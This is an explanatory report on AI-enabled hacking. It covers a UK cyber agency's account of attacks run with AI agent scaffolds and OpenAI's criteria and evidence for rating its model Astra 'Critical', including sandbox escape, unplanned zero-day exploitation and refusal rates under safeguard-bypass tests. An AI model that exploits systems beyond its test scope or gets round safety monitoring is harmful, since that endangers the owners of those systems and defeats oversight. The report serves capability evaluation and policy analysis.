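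Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using scaffolds originally built for authorised security testing. One of them, Artex, reportedly helped compromise the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They were easy to detect because they were noisy, though the NCSC warned that future scaffolds might be stealthier.

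The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these scaffolds, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that roughly matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate tasks, came out in June, three months before the rise began. The timing doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 or similar models caused the rise, but it suggests that the spread of attacks depends on when capable models become cheap and easy to use, and not only on when the best model reaches a new score.

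### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses evidence of hacking ability to rate models, and the rating determines which safeguards a model needs. A model is rated "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It could do so by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026.

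A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions, set out in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

- It can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when it receives only a high-level goal.

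OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

Most of the evidence OpenAI published at the time concerns zero-day exploits. While being tested on OpenAI's newer set of browser flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test. OpenAI also cited tests by its experts in which Astra's attacks escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full privileges on a hardened operating system.

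These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack some well-protected software. They are weaker evidence that it can attack "many" critical systems at every level of severity, because OpenAI described only a few targets and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether its examples were broad enough.

AISI's later results on Zero Energy bear more directly on the ability to plan and carry out a complete attack. The models received a high-level goal but no planned route, and Zorz reports that they devised new techniques to reach it. The main doubt is whether Zero Energy was a hardened target, since it had no staff to respond and the models started with more access than AISI intended. If a hardened target must include people who can interrupt an attack, OpenAI's hardened-target condition for a Critical rating remains unproven. The rating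 requires only one of OpenAI's two conditions, so this doubt alone wouldn't overturn it.

The rating describes what a model can do with suitable tools and access, not what every customer can get it to do. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone aren't enough, because Astra didn't refuse the other 8.5%. OpenAI also planned to add monitoring and restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, which might block some of those requests.

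CTF scores contributed to OpenAI's High ratings, but its published case for a Critical rating relies on exploits for real software and expert judgement. This evidence is more relevant to operational hacking but harder for outsiders to reproduce. AISI's tests partly make up for that, because AISI is a government body that did not build the model. However, the tests don't show how often Astra would succeed against an organisation whose staff noticed it after ten minutes.
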